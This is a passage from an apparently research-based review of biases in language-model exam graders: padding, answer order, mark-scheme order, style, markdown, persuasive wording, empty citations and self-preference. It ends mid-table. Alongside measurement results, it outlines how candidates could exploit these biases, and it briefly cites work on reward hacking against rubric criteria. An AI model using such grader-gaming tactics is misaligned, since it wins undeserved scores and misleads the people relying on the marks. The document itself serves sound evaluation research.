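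Copying had the opposite effect on an older kind of engine. Ravindran and Choi (2025) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* that a fine-tuned DeBERTa model was highly susceptible to duplicated text. Walsh and Ivan put the average gain in that study at 0.93 marks on a scale from 1 to 6. An engine trained directly on marked essays can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, whereas a second copy of an answer gives the Acuity system no new behaviour to detect. The two studies also used different tests and answer lengths, so the type of engine may not fully explain the difference.

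### Answers marked against a detailed mark scheme

A mark scheme may protect against length bias by telling the grader what to look for. Most of the evidence comes from answers that language models wrote. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answer 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. All six configurations then marked all the answers against rubrics, which included the official answer where the exam board had published one.

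Claude's answers averaged about 520 characters and GPT's about 230, but their average marks were almost equal, at 0.875 of full marks for Claude and 0.868 for GPT. At the highest level of effort, GPT's answers scored 0.055 higher than Claude's, although Claude's were 2.3 times as long. On any single question, however, longer answers tended to score higher, with a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. Lin's explanation is that an answer that covers more of the rubric is both longer and better, while a wordier style adds length without adding coverage.

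These results count against a large length bias but do not exclude a small one. If Claude's answers had slightly weaker content and the judges rewarded their length, the average marks could still be equal. Ruling this out would require grading the same answers with and without padding. The judges also gave all six writers nearly the same marks on the essays, and without human markers Lin cannot tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges could not tell them apart. Lin's evidence is therefore stronger for questions with a definite answer than for essays.

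Removing the official answer as well as the criteria raised marks by 7.4% of full marks and made the judges agree less. Lin did not test whether this also made the judges favour longer answers, which would matter for essay questions that have no single right answer.

*NoeVera* (2026), which compared AI systems, also found that length had little effect on scores when the graders used a rubric. Two language models scored each response, and a regression then estimated what each system would have scored at a common length of 1,240 words. The adjustment changed scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and left every ranking the same.

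The link between length and marks also depends on the type of criterion in the mark scheme. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a relevant fact, from criteria that reward the absence of a fault. In 4,000 responses from a model at different stages of training, longer responses met more of the presence criteria, but length had almost no relationship with meeting the absence criteria. This is a correlation, and longer responses may have met more criteria because they had more content.

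A point-based mark scheme that ignores wrong statements checks only whether correct points are present, so a wrong guess loses the candidate time but no marks. A candidate who adds five guesses, each with a 20% chance of earning one mark, gains one mark on average. Deducting a quarter of a mark for each wrong guess would cancel that gain, because four of the five guesses are expected to miss. A human marker who followed the same scheme would give the same marks, so this weakness makes the software more exploitable than an examiner only if it accepts vague guesses that the examiner would reject.

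### Under exam conditions

Most of the experiments on padding show the judge both versions of an answer side by side. An exam grader almost never sees two versions of one answer, and repetition may be easier to spot beside the original. A preference for the longer version in 70% of pairs also doesn't show how many marks the padding would earn. Walsh and Ivan's design is closer to single-answer scoring because their system marked each version separately, but their answers averaged only 54 words and may be a poor guide to a two-hour essay paper.

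When an exam has a word limit, a candidate who has reached it has to remove content to add filler. Soumik's trimming test suggests that removing a large amount of content would lower the mark from any of the five judges. Candidates below the limit can still add filler without cutting anything.

Time has a similar effect. If a candidate writes 20 words a minute by hand, restating the scenario in Walsh and Ivan's test would take about two minutes and gain no marks, while adding the stock sentence would take about 36 seconds and gain 0.17 marks out of 5. On a computer that allows copying and pasting, duplicating a whole answer takes a few seconds, so for an exam body that uses a fine-tuned engine like Ravindran and Choi's, duplication is a greater risk in typed exams than in handwritten ones.

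## Experiments on the order in which answers are presented

Experiments on length change the answer. Experiments on order leave every answer alone and change only where it appears in the prompt.

### The swap test

In a swap test, a judge compares answer A with answer B, then B with A. A judge that responds only to quality picks the same answer both times. If it picks the answer shown first both times, or the one shown second both times, it has reversed its decision. The consistency rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. The preference for first place is the share of all decisions that go to the answer shown first, which is 50% for a judge that favours neither place.

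Suppose two invented judges each compare 100 pairs of scripts in both orders.

| | Same script both times | First place both times | Second place both times | Consistency rate | Decisions for first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80 | 18 | 2 | 80% | 58% |
| Judge 2 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 50% |

Each consistent pair adds one decision for first place and one for second, because the winning script appears once in each position. Judge 1 therefore chose first place 80 + (2 × 18) = 116 times out of 200, or 58%. Judge 2 has no overall preference for either position, but it reversed its decision on twice as many pairs. An exam body needs both figures, because the last column alone would make Judge 2 look like the better choice.

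### Results from 2023 and 2024

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the swap test on chatbots' answers to 80 questions. In the prompt, they told the judge not to let the order of the answers affect its judgement.

| Judge | Answers compared | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Vicuna and ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
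| GPT-4 | Vicuna and Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | Vicuna and ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Vicuna and Alpaca | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

GPT-4 favoured the answer presented first, and ChatGPT favoured the one presented second. Swapping the order reversed both graders' decisions less often when they compared Vicuna with Alpaca, probably because Alpaca's answers were so much worse that order could not make up the difference. GPT-4 often reversed its decision when the two answers' scores were within 1 point of each other on a ten-point scale, but seldom when they were 3 or more points apart.

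Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), whose paper shares the title *Judging the Judges* with Soumik's, tested 15 judges. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chatbots, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same verdict in both orders on 82% of pairs, and Claude 3 Haiku did so on 57%. On a set of software-development tasks, Claude 3 Haiku's rate fell to 23%, and it strongly preferred the answer shown second. When the researchers repeated some comparisons without changing the order, the strongest judges gave their most common verdict at least 95% of the time, so random variation explains few of their reversals.

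Shi and colleagues report that judges are more consistent when the gap in quality is wider, but this result follows partly from how they measure the gap. They use the distance of a chatbot's win rate from 50%, and they count each reversed pair as half a win. If a judge reverses on 40% of pairs, the win rate must lie between 20% and 80%, so only a consistent judge can produce a very wide gap. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing research papers and taking the gap from reviewers' scores. It also found more consistent decisions when the gap was wider, but the link was weak. Most of its pairs had a substantial gap, so it may have missed a stronger effect among close pairs.

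If the finding holds for exams, order matters most between scripts of similar quality, such as those just above and below a grade boundary.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The preference for answers in one position has become very small in some newer models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released between 2024 and March 2026. On MT-Bench, the share of decisions favouring the answer shown first differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.3 for GPT-5.4. The largest difference was 19.2 points, for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have affected the results.

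Reversals were still common. Among the 16 judges given a fuller swap test, the median judge reversed 9% of its decisions on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed less often on the harder set. Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal the problem. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of all the judges but also the strongest preference for one position.

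Small models are cheap to run, which matters to an exam body with thousands of scripts, but they can be very sensitive to order. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of 1,120 pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the same pattern as in the invented Judge 2. GPT-4.1-mini mostly chose the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which could be chance, but order had a significant effect on 24 when the study tested each question separately.

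A judge's position bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points away from an even split in the MT-Bench test. On summaries of news articles, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 795 pairs in which Haiku chose the same position in both orders, and in 794 of them it chose the second. The wording of the prompt matters too. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) gave Gemma 4 two documents that disagreed about a fact. The effect of their order varied at least fivefold, depending on the wording of the headings and how closely the documents repeated each other. An exam body therefore has to run the swap test with its own prompt and exam scripts.

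### The order of the mark scheme

Even when a model scores one answer at a time, the prompt lists the levels of the mark scheme in some order. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models mark answers from 1 to 5. The standard prompt described the levels from 1 up to 5 and included no reference answer. They then changed one part of the prompt at a time. These are the results for two of the models on 2,780 answers.

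| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o marks that changed | Qwen3-8B marks that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Levels listed in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters A to E instead of numbers | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals instead of numbers | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer added, labelled as worth 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Listing the levels from 5 down to 1 changed GPT-4o's marks by an average of 0.29, but their rank correlation with human marks barely changed, from 0.57 to 0.58. An exam body that checked only the correlation would not notice that nearly a quarter of candidates had received a different mark. Li and colleagues do not report running the standard prompt twice, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. However, they set the temperature to zero, which should keep such variation small.

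The last row combines the effect of the reference answer with the effect of its label. Many of those changes were probably improvements, since a reference answer worth full marks generally brought the models closest to human markers. Reference answers labelled 1, 2, 3 or 4 made DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models more likely to give that same score. An exam body that includes a single mid-scoring script in the prompt as an example could therefore pull other candidates' marks towards the middle.

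Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the list of scores so that every score appeared equally often in every place. This let them separate a judge's preference for a score from its preference for a place in the list. A judge with no preference for place would choose each of the five places 20% of the time. When marking summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first place, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%.

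When one prompt asked for marks on several criteria, changing the order of the criteria also moved the average mark for one criterion by up to 0.80 on a five-point scale. Telling the models to ignore the order of the score levels made almost no difference to that bias. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third.

The order in which a prompt lists the levels does not shift every candidate's mark equally, so grade boundaries set after marking cannot fully correct for it, even when every answer goes into the same prompt. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each question, first with the levels in one fixed order and then by averaging marks over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the judge and the questions. Some of these changes may only have broken ties, because a judge gives whole marks when the order is fixed,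 while an average can fall between them.

### Who controls the position in an exam

In pairwise marking, the software decides which script appears first. No More Marking tested the effect of order by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare stories by 10-year-olds in both orders. Reversing the order changed 23% of 398 decisions, and the model favoured the second script. Human judges chose the script on the left in 51% of 37 million decisions. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the human figure measures overall preference for one side rather than how often a swap would change a decision.

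The cost to a candidate depends on how the software assigns the order. The Bradley–Terry model can include an order effect, β, an extension that *DIAL* (2026) traces back to 1977:

P(*i* beats *j* when *i* comes first) = exp(θ*ᵢ* + β) / (exp(θ*ᵢ* + β) + exp(θ*ⱼ*)).

If the first of two equal scripts wins 60% of the time, β is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the software orders scripts by candidate number and ignores β when it computes the scores, the candidate with the lowest number comes first in every comparison and gains the full 0.41 units of quality. If the order is random and each script has 20 comparisons, about 13% of candidates come first 13 times or more. Coming first exactly 13 times is worth 0.41 × (13 − 7)/20, or 0.12 units. With only 20 comparisons, the standard error is already about 0.45 units, so random order adds little to the luck in the result, but a fixed order gives some candidates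 a real advantage. Placing every script first in exactly half of its comparisons removes the average effect without any extra calls to the model.

When software marks several scripts in one prompt, each script can appear in more positions. Shi and colleagues had four judges pick the best of three answers, with each answer taking each position once. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 76% with two answers to 68% with three, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 70% to 34%. Some fall is inevitable because the judge has to make the same choice three times instead of twice. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the most position bias when the judge ranked a list directly and the least when it used an intermediate step.

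Candidates don't normally control their place in such a list either. They could if the software listed coursework in order of submission, because they could then submit early. Shuffling the scripts prevents this, and marking one script per call removes the problem entirely.

Candidates can choose where to put their strongest material within a long answer. Putting the best point first requires no extra time or knowledge, so it would be an easy way to exploit a grader that gave most weight to the opening. No known study tests this directly on an LLM grader. The nearest evidence concerns SkipFlow, an older neural essay-scoring engine. According to *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), it relied mainly on the first 30% of an essay. Shuffling all the sentences changed its scores by only 10%, and those of a second neural engine by 2%. Both engines scored essays largely on the words in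 them, and language models may behave quite differently.

A direct test could use questions that ask for three separate reasons. Researchers would move the strongest reason from first to last, keep the wording the same and have the grader mark each version in a separate call. Human examiners would need to mark both versions too, because people also give extra weight to what they read first. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) cites as the classic example a 1946 experiment by Solomon Asch, in which people judged a person from a list of descriptive words. The grader would count as exploitable only if the order of the reasons raised its marks more than it raised the examiners' marks.

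### Averaging over both orders

The usual remedy for position bias in pairwise marking is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results. Wang and colleagues tested this by averaging each answer's scores across the two orders. Because this doubles the number of calls, a fair test compares it with a judge that makes the same number of calls in one order. With six evaluations per pair, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 60.9% of the 80 questions when all six used the same order and on 62.5% when three used each order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. With so few questions, both gains could be due to chance.

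Sending the 20% of answer pairs with the most conflicting verdicts to people raised GPT-4's agreement with the human majority to 73.8%. Much of that gain was automatic, because the human majority's verdicts on those pairs were also the standard for measuring agreement.

An exam with 5,000 scripts and 20 comparisons per script needs 50,000 calls, or 100,000 if each comparison runs in both orders. The same 100,000 calls could instead give each script 40 different comparisons, with the script shown first in 20 of them. That would balance the order equally well and cut the standard error from about 0.45 to 0.32. Running both orders on a sample of pairs would still be worthwhile, because only this shows how often the judge's verdict changes when the order is reversed.

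For single-answer scoring, the equivalent remedy is to average the scores from several orders of the mark scheme. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, this clearly improved agreement with human markers in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Among the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from averaging over ten, while repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8% of the ten-order improvement.

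If a grader reverses its decision when two answers are swapped, averaging over both orders produces something close to a tie. That is fair to both candidates but doesn't show which script is better, so it may have little effect on agreement with human markers. In *LCES* (2025), which had language models compare essays by learners of English, Mistral-7B reversed 51.4% of its decisions. Correcting for order raised its QWK from 0.510 to 0.536, while GPT-4o-mini's QWK fell slightly, from 0.664 to 0.658.

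Averaging over both orders also does not reduce length or style bias, because a padded script is the same length in either position. A judge that always chose the longer script would have a consistency rate of 100%.

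## Experiments on style, vocabulary and formatting

Candidates choose their own words and, in a typed exam, their own layout, so they can exploit a style bias far more easily than a position bias. Most experiments on student answers make good writing worse and measure the marks lost. Fewer experiments test what a candidate gaming the grader would do, which is to polish an answer without improving its content.

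### Marks lost for poor style

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote a correct answer in standard English to each of 60 questions: 20 in mathematics, 20 in Python programming and 20 essay questions on social topics. They then rewrote each answer in three ways without changing its content: one version had grammar and spelling errors, one used slang, and one imitated the phrasing of non-native speakers. The slang version of an algebra answer includes "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides" and ends with "boom x = 4".

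Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored the original and altered answers from 1 to 10. Both models took marks off the essays even though the prompt instructed them not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style, informal language or non-standard English.

| Change to the essay | Llama: marks lost | Llama: Cohen's *d* | Qwen: marks lost | Qwen: Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
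| Informal language | 1.90 | 4.25 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

All six losses were statistically significant. Outside the essays, the only significant loss was the 0.40 marks Qwen took off maths answers with non-native phrasing. Llama took 0.35 marks off maths answers in slang, but this could be due to chance. Most programming marks hardly changed.

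The effect sizes are much larger than the 0.16 that Walsh and Ivan found for a stock sentence, but the two studies calculated *d* differently. Jadhav and colleagues' *p*-values imply that they divided the average loss by the standard deviation of the losses, whereas Walsh and Ivan divided by the spread of the scores themselves. Jadhav and colleagues' *d* therefore mainly shows how consistent a loss was. For Llama and slang, the standard deviation of the losses is 1.90/4.25, or 0.45 marks, so nearly every essay lost about two marks.

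Jadhav and colleagues conclude that style matters more when marking requires more judgement, but other explanations are possible. The prompt named the subject, and a model marking "Essay/Writing" may treat style as part of the task regardless of its other instructions. Slang can also make an argument less precise, whereas "boom x = 4" is as exact as "x = 4", so some of the essays may have lost marks for content. In maths, both models gave nearly full marks to most answers, which left little variation to measure.

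The design has other limits. The researchers wrote all the answers themselves, so the errors may not resemble those of real students. They set one human score per question, between 7 and 10, and did not have people mark the altered versions. The results therefore show how much two models deducted, but not whether a human examiner would have deducted less.

Some systems react little to poor writing. When Walsh and Ivan changed a random 30% of the characters in their 545 student answers, which leaves a sentence barely legible, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. They cite an earlier study in which spelling errors greatly affected human raters' scores, so their system may be fairer than people on spelling. Their system uses newer models than those Jadhav and colleagues tested and checks for named behaviours before computing a score, and either difference could explain the result.

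### Why a penalty is not a gain

The experiment by Jadhav and colleagues cannot distinguish a grader that treats all standard English alike from one that gives more marks as the prose becomes more ornate, if both take 1.9 marks off an essay in slang. A candidate who already writes standard English could game only the second grader.

A candidate who replaces slang with standard English recovers the 1.9 marks and gets roughly the mark the content deserves. The penalty is unfair to candidates who cannot make that change, especially those writing in a second language, who also face the first-language effects in TOEFL essays and the false flags covered later. But Jadhav and colleagues started only from strong answers, so their experiment could not show that polish lifts a weak answer above the mark it deserves. A test of gaming needs a weak or average answer, a more polished version with the same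 content, and human marks for both.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) came close to such a test. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions correctly, with factual errors, or in a learner's English, and checked the results by hand. One false answer about stress recommended 10 cups of coffee a day. Experts, crowd workers and two language models compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated answer should win about ten times as often as it loses.

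| Answer of about 100 words | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, standard English | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, grammatical errors | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Major factual errors, standard English | 892 | 861 | 979 |

For an answer rated *R_A* against one rated *R_B*, the expected share of wins is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R_B* − *R_A*)/400)).

By this formula, the fluent but false answer would beat the correct but ungrammatical one 63% of the time when GPT-4 judged and only 22% when experts did. The models' prompt covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, but did not mention grammar. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are rough, but they differ widely from GPT-4's.

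Both models are now old, but the remedy Wu and Aji tried is still relevant to exams. They had the judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which made GPT-4 much better at taking factual errors into account. A mark scheme with separate marks for content and language does something similar.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) report that LLM judges' preferences among chatbots did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, meaning how well a model behaves as its developers intend. This is a reason to be cautious about using a judge's preference to measure quality. However, the study compared whole chatbots, so it cannot show how many marks a change of style would earn for one answer.

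### Harder words and a confident tone

Walsh and Ivan also tested the effect of raising the reading level. They had GPT-5 mini rewrite each answer at several reading levels while keeping its meaning, and measured the level with a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. The hardest versions were at grade 13.2, against 10.5 for the originals. Their sentences were not longer on average than those in the originals, so the higher grade came from longer words. The average score rose from 3.11 for the originals to 3.22 for the hardest versions on the five-point scale (*d* = 0.10). The simplest versions, at grade 3.2, scored 2.89.

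A gain of 0.11 marks is small, and clearer wording may explain some of it, which can't be ruled out because no human marked the rewrites. The designers also meant this system to ignore writing quality, so a prompted model marking a history essay might give the same words a larger gain.

A feature-based engine may be easier to influence if it measures vocabulary directly. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) points out that excessive synonyms or needless technical terms can mislead a measure of lexical diversity or sophistication. Without human oversight, a candidate could score higher on that measure by memorising a list of rare words.

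The effect of confident wording is harder to assess, because most of the evidence concerns the penalty for sounding unsure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges on answers containing expressions of certainty or doubt that did not affect correctness. Most judges marked down both, but doubt more heavily. A candidate may therefore gain by deleting "perhaps", but may not gain by adding "certainly". In a history exam, "perhaps" can be the right word for thin evidence, so a grader with this bias would favour candidates who overstate their case.

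In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of polish and content on judges' scores. They took 600 research ideas from conference papers and had a language model write several versions of each. Some versions kept the content but described it in grander or more confident terms, while others used persuasive language to hide missing support or flawed reasoning. Judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

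Four general-purpose judges scored a plain version of a strong idea above a hyped version of a weak one only 55.4% of the time on average. Rates were lowest for Llama-3.1-8B (1–25%) and highest for Qwen3.5-4B (85–94%), and each judge's rate varied with how much background literature it received. Asking the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring raised the average only to 57.1%.

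Ji and colleagues counted ties as failures, so the hyped idea did not necessarily win the remaining 44.6% of comparisons. In another set of comparisons, which did not deliberately combine weak ideas with the heaviest hype, the judges scored the stronger idea higher only 50.4% of the time. The hype may therefore have added little to their existing inability to tell good ideas from bad ones.

When only the style changed, turnover in the judges' top 30 ideas was 15.9%. The study's main measure of style bias treats rises and falls alike, so it does not show whether a confident or grand style helped. Some rewrites also changed the quality. Human annotators thought that 82.5% of the most heavily hyped versions were as good as the original, compared with 95% of the simple paraphrases.

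### Headings, lists and bold text

Formatting is easier to test separately from content, because a paragraph can become a list without losing a fact. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. As in the padding test, the score is the share of pairs won by markdown minus the share won by plain prose.

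| Judge | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |

The four judges other than GPT-4o had a strong preference, clearly stronger than any position bias in the same study. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

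Clear layout can help a reader, so Soumik also asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with a strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the human figure could be wrong by more than 10 points in either direction, so the difference between people and judges is convincing at 97% but less so at 73%.

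Even a strong preference for one layout in a pairwise test may add few marks in an exam. When two answers differ only in layout, a tiny preference can decide every comparison. Under single-answer scoring, the same preference might never raise an answer by a whole mark. Pairwise marking is more exposed to layout effects, particularly when it compares scripts of similar quality. Candidates who write by hand can still number their points and underline key terms, but this formatting will affect the mark only if the transcription keeps it.

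### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Members of the public also respond to layout and length, as the votes on Chatbot Arena show. The organisation behind the site, LMSYS, introduced "style control" to separate these effects from the quality of the chatbots. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, which adds style features to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(*A* beats *B*) = logistic[(β*_A* − β*_B*) + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄]

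The β terms are the strengths of the two chatbots. The four *z* terms are the differences between their answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Each γ is the weight of one of these differences.

1. For each feature, divide the difference between the two answers by their sum. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words), the result is 20/1,020, or 0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is 20/60, or 0.33, because the same difference matters more in short answers.
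2. Put the results for all the features on a common scale, then fit the β and γ terms together so that the model predicts the votes as well as possible.
3. Rank the chatbots by β alone.

The weight for length was 0.249, far above the weights for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If two chatbots were equally good, one extra unit of length on the common scale would raise a chatbot's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and one extra unit of lists would raise it to 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

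Length and layout were not assigned at random in these votes, so the weights may partly reflect the quality of the answers. LMSYS gives the example of explaining the reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Arena notes the same problem with its later control for positive and negative sentiment. As with the length correction, an exam body that used style control could take marks from candidates whose headings reflected a well-organised argument.

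The weights also vary between groups of voters and versions of the model. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons of 116 chatbots on a French voting site. Bold text had the strongest link with votes of any formatting feature, but the weakest in the LMSYS model. The French formatting estimates do not control for length, which may explain part of the difference. The estimated effects of headings and lists each fell by about 60% when the model included all the formatting features at once. The chatbots' ratings with and without formatting control had a correlation of 0.985, so the correction mattered for only a few chatbots.

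### Persuasion and empty citations

Maths solutions are a good test of whether persuasive language sways a grader, because wording cannot make a wrong solution correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive language to otherwise identical solutions from six sets of maths problems. The added language raised the scores of incorrect solutions by up to 8% on average, and the effect persisted with prompts written to counter it. This is clearer evidence of an undeserved gain than any style penalty, though an examiner would probably find such language strange in a maths script.

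*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested a subtler appeal to authority by labelling answers by author. In the test where GPT-4o reacted most strongly, moving an "expert" label from one answer to the other changed how often it chose the first answer by 18 percentage points, while moving a "human" label changed it by 7. Judges rarely mentioned these labels when explaining their choices, which is further evidence that a grader's explanation cannot rule out bias.

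Candidates can appeal to authority by naming an expert or a study in their answers. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reviews research in which such appeals raised LLM judges' scores even when the prompt warned against them. Nobody appears to have tested an LLM grader on exam answers with citations that add no support. An experiment could compare the same answer with no citation, a real but irrelevant one, and an invented one. If both citations earned marks from the LLM grader but not from human examiners, candidates could gain marks in a closed-book exam by memorising a few surnames and dates.

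### Prose that resembles a language model's

Candidates who write their own answers can still learn to imitate a language model's style. This might raise their marks, because *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that some LLM judges give disproportionately high scores to their own text, even when it isn't labelled as theirs.

One explanation is familiarity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th of *N* words before seeing it, then

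perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*].

A text has a perplexity of 2 if the model gave each word a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gave each word a probability of 0.1. A model's own prose usually has a low perplexity for that model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that models favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. This held whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, which suggests that it favoured predictable prose rather than its own work as such.

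Familiarity does not fully explain why judges favour their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this preference as a ratio, with values above 1 indicating self-preference. Among the quarter of answers most predictable to each judge, the ratio was still 1.48 for programming tasks, though only 1.03 for health questions. On the programming tasks it reached 1.88 when the judge recognised the text as its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies on judges from the same family and judges that behave alike, and reports that the preference can also extend to other models.

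Much of what looks like self-preference may reflect real quality, because a strong model writes better answers than a weak one and a fair judge should prefer them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a reference judgement of an answer's quality from the score that a model gives itself. For questions that the judge got wrong, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures how much more often the judge favours its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. Without that comparison, a judge that is merely unsure about a hard question can look biased. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that such uncertainty accounts for roughly 90% of measured self-preference.

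Human readers do not consistently share the preference for model prose. According to *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), people who favoured human-written essays found them more coherent and sincere, while the machine essays often had abrupt transitions and an instructive tone. But readers did not always prefer the human texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured essay quality with a language model and weighted the results to match the ratings of five admissions officers. Quality rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, most of all among international applicants. AI can therefore improve an essay in ways that experts value, even though, as the title says, AI-written essays were penalized.

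The likely size of the gain in an exam depends on whether the judge is responding to quality or to familiarity. If it is quality, a candidate who learns from a model's prose may deserve the extra marks, but if it is familiarity, smooth and predictable phrases could raise the mark for an empty answer. The evidence supports some role for familiarity, but most of it comes from comparisons of chatbots, whose answers differ in content as well as style.

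### Language exams and science exams

Style is part of what a language exam measures, so it is right for an LLM grader to give better marks for the stylistic qualities that the mark scheme names, such as accurate grammar and a suitable register. This does not justify rewarding bold text or prose that a model can easily predict.

A grader can also reward the right quality by the wrong amount. If an essay exam gives 20% of its marks for language, style should affect at most 2 marks out of 10. Llama's average deduction of 1.90 for slang would use up nearly all of those marks, even if the essay had good spelling, a wide vocabulary and a clear structure. Qwen's deduction of 0.30 for grammar errors might be too lenient. Comparing these deductions with human marks for the same pair of essays would show how far off they are.

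In a science exam with no marks for language, a change of style should not change the mark. Jadhav and colleagues found small effects on maths and programming, which suggests that graders can sometimes ignore style, at least with correct answers. But Hwang and colleagues found gains for wrong maths solutions, which shows that graders can also fail to ignore it.

Vocabulary is harder to separate from content in science. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* found that Qwen 2.5-72B's marks for short science answers were sensitive to replacing words with synonyms. Changing a mark because "large" replaced "big" would be a fault, but "speed" and "velocity" mean different things in physics, so an examiner might rightly change the mark if one replaced the other. A fair test of style bias would have subject experts approve every substitution before grading.

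## What language-model marks track in real student essays

Most of the experiments so far changed an answer, or its place in a prompt, and measured how the judge responded. Studies of real scripts instead compare a model's marks with examiners' marks on unaltered essays and look for features that correlate with either. These studies cover full-length work by ordinary students, but they cannot separate the effect of an essay's feature on its marks from the effect of everything else about the student who wrote it.

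### Psychology essays from three universities

In OpRaise, a project led by the University of Cambridge, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 essays by 125 psychology students. The students had written the essays for formal assessments between 2022 and 2025, and examiners had already marked them out of 100. The researchers combined the three models' marks into a weighted average and compared it with the examiners' mark. The "same band" column shows the share of essays for which the two marks fell in the same degree class (first, upper second, lower second, third or fail).

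| University | Essays | Same band | Average gap in marks | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
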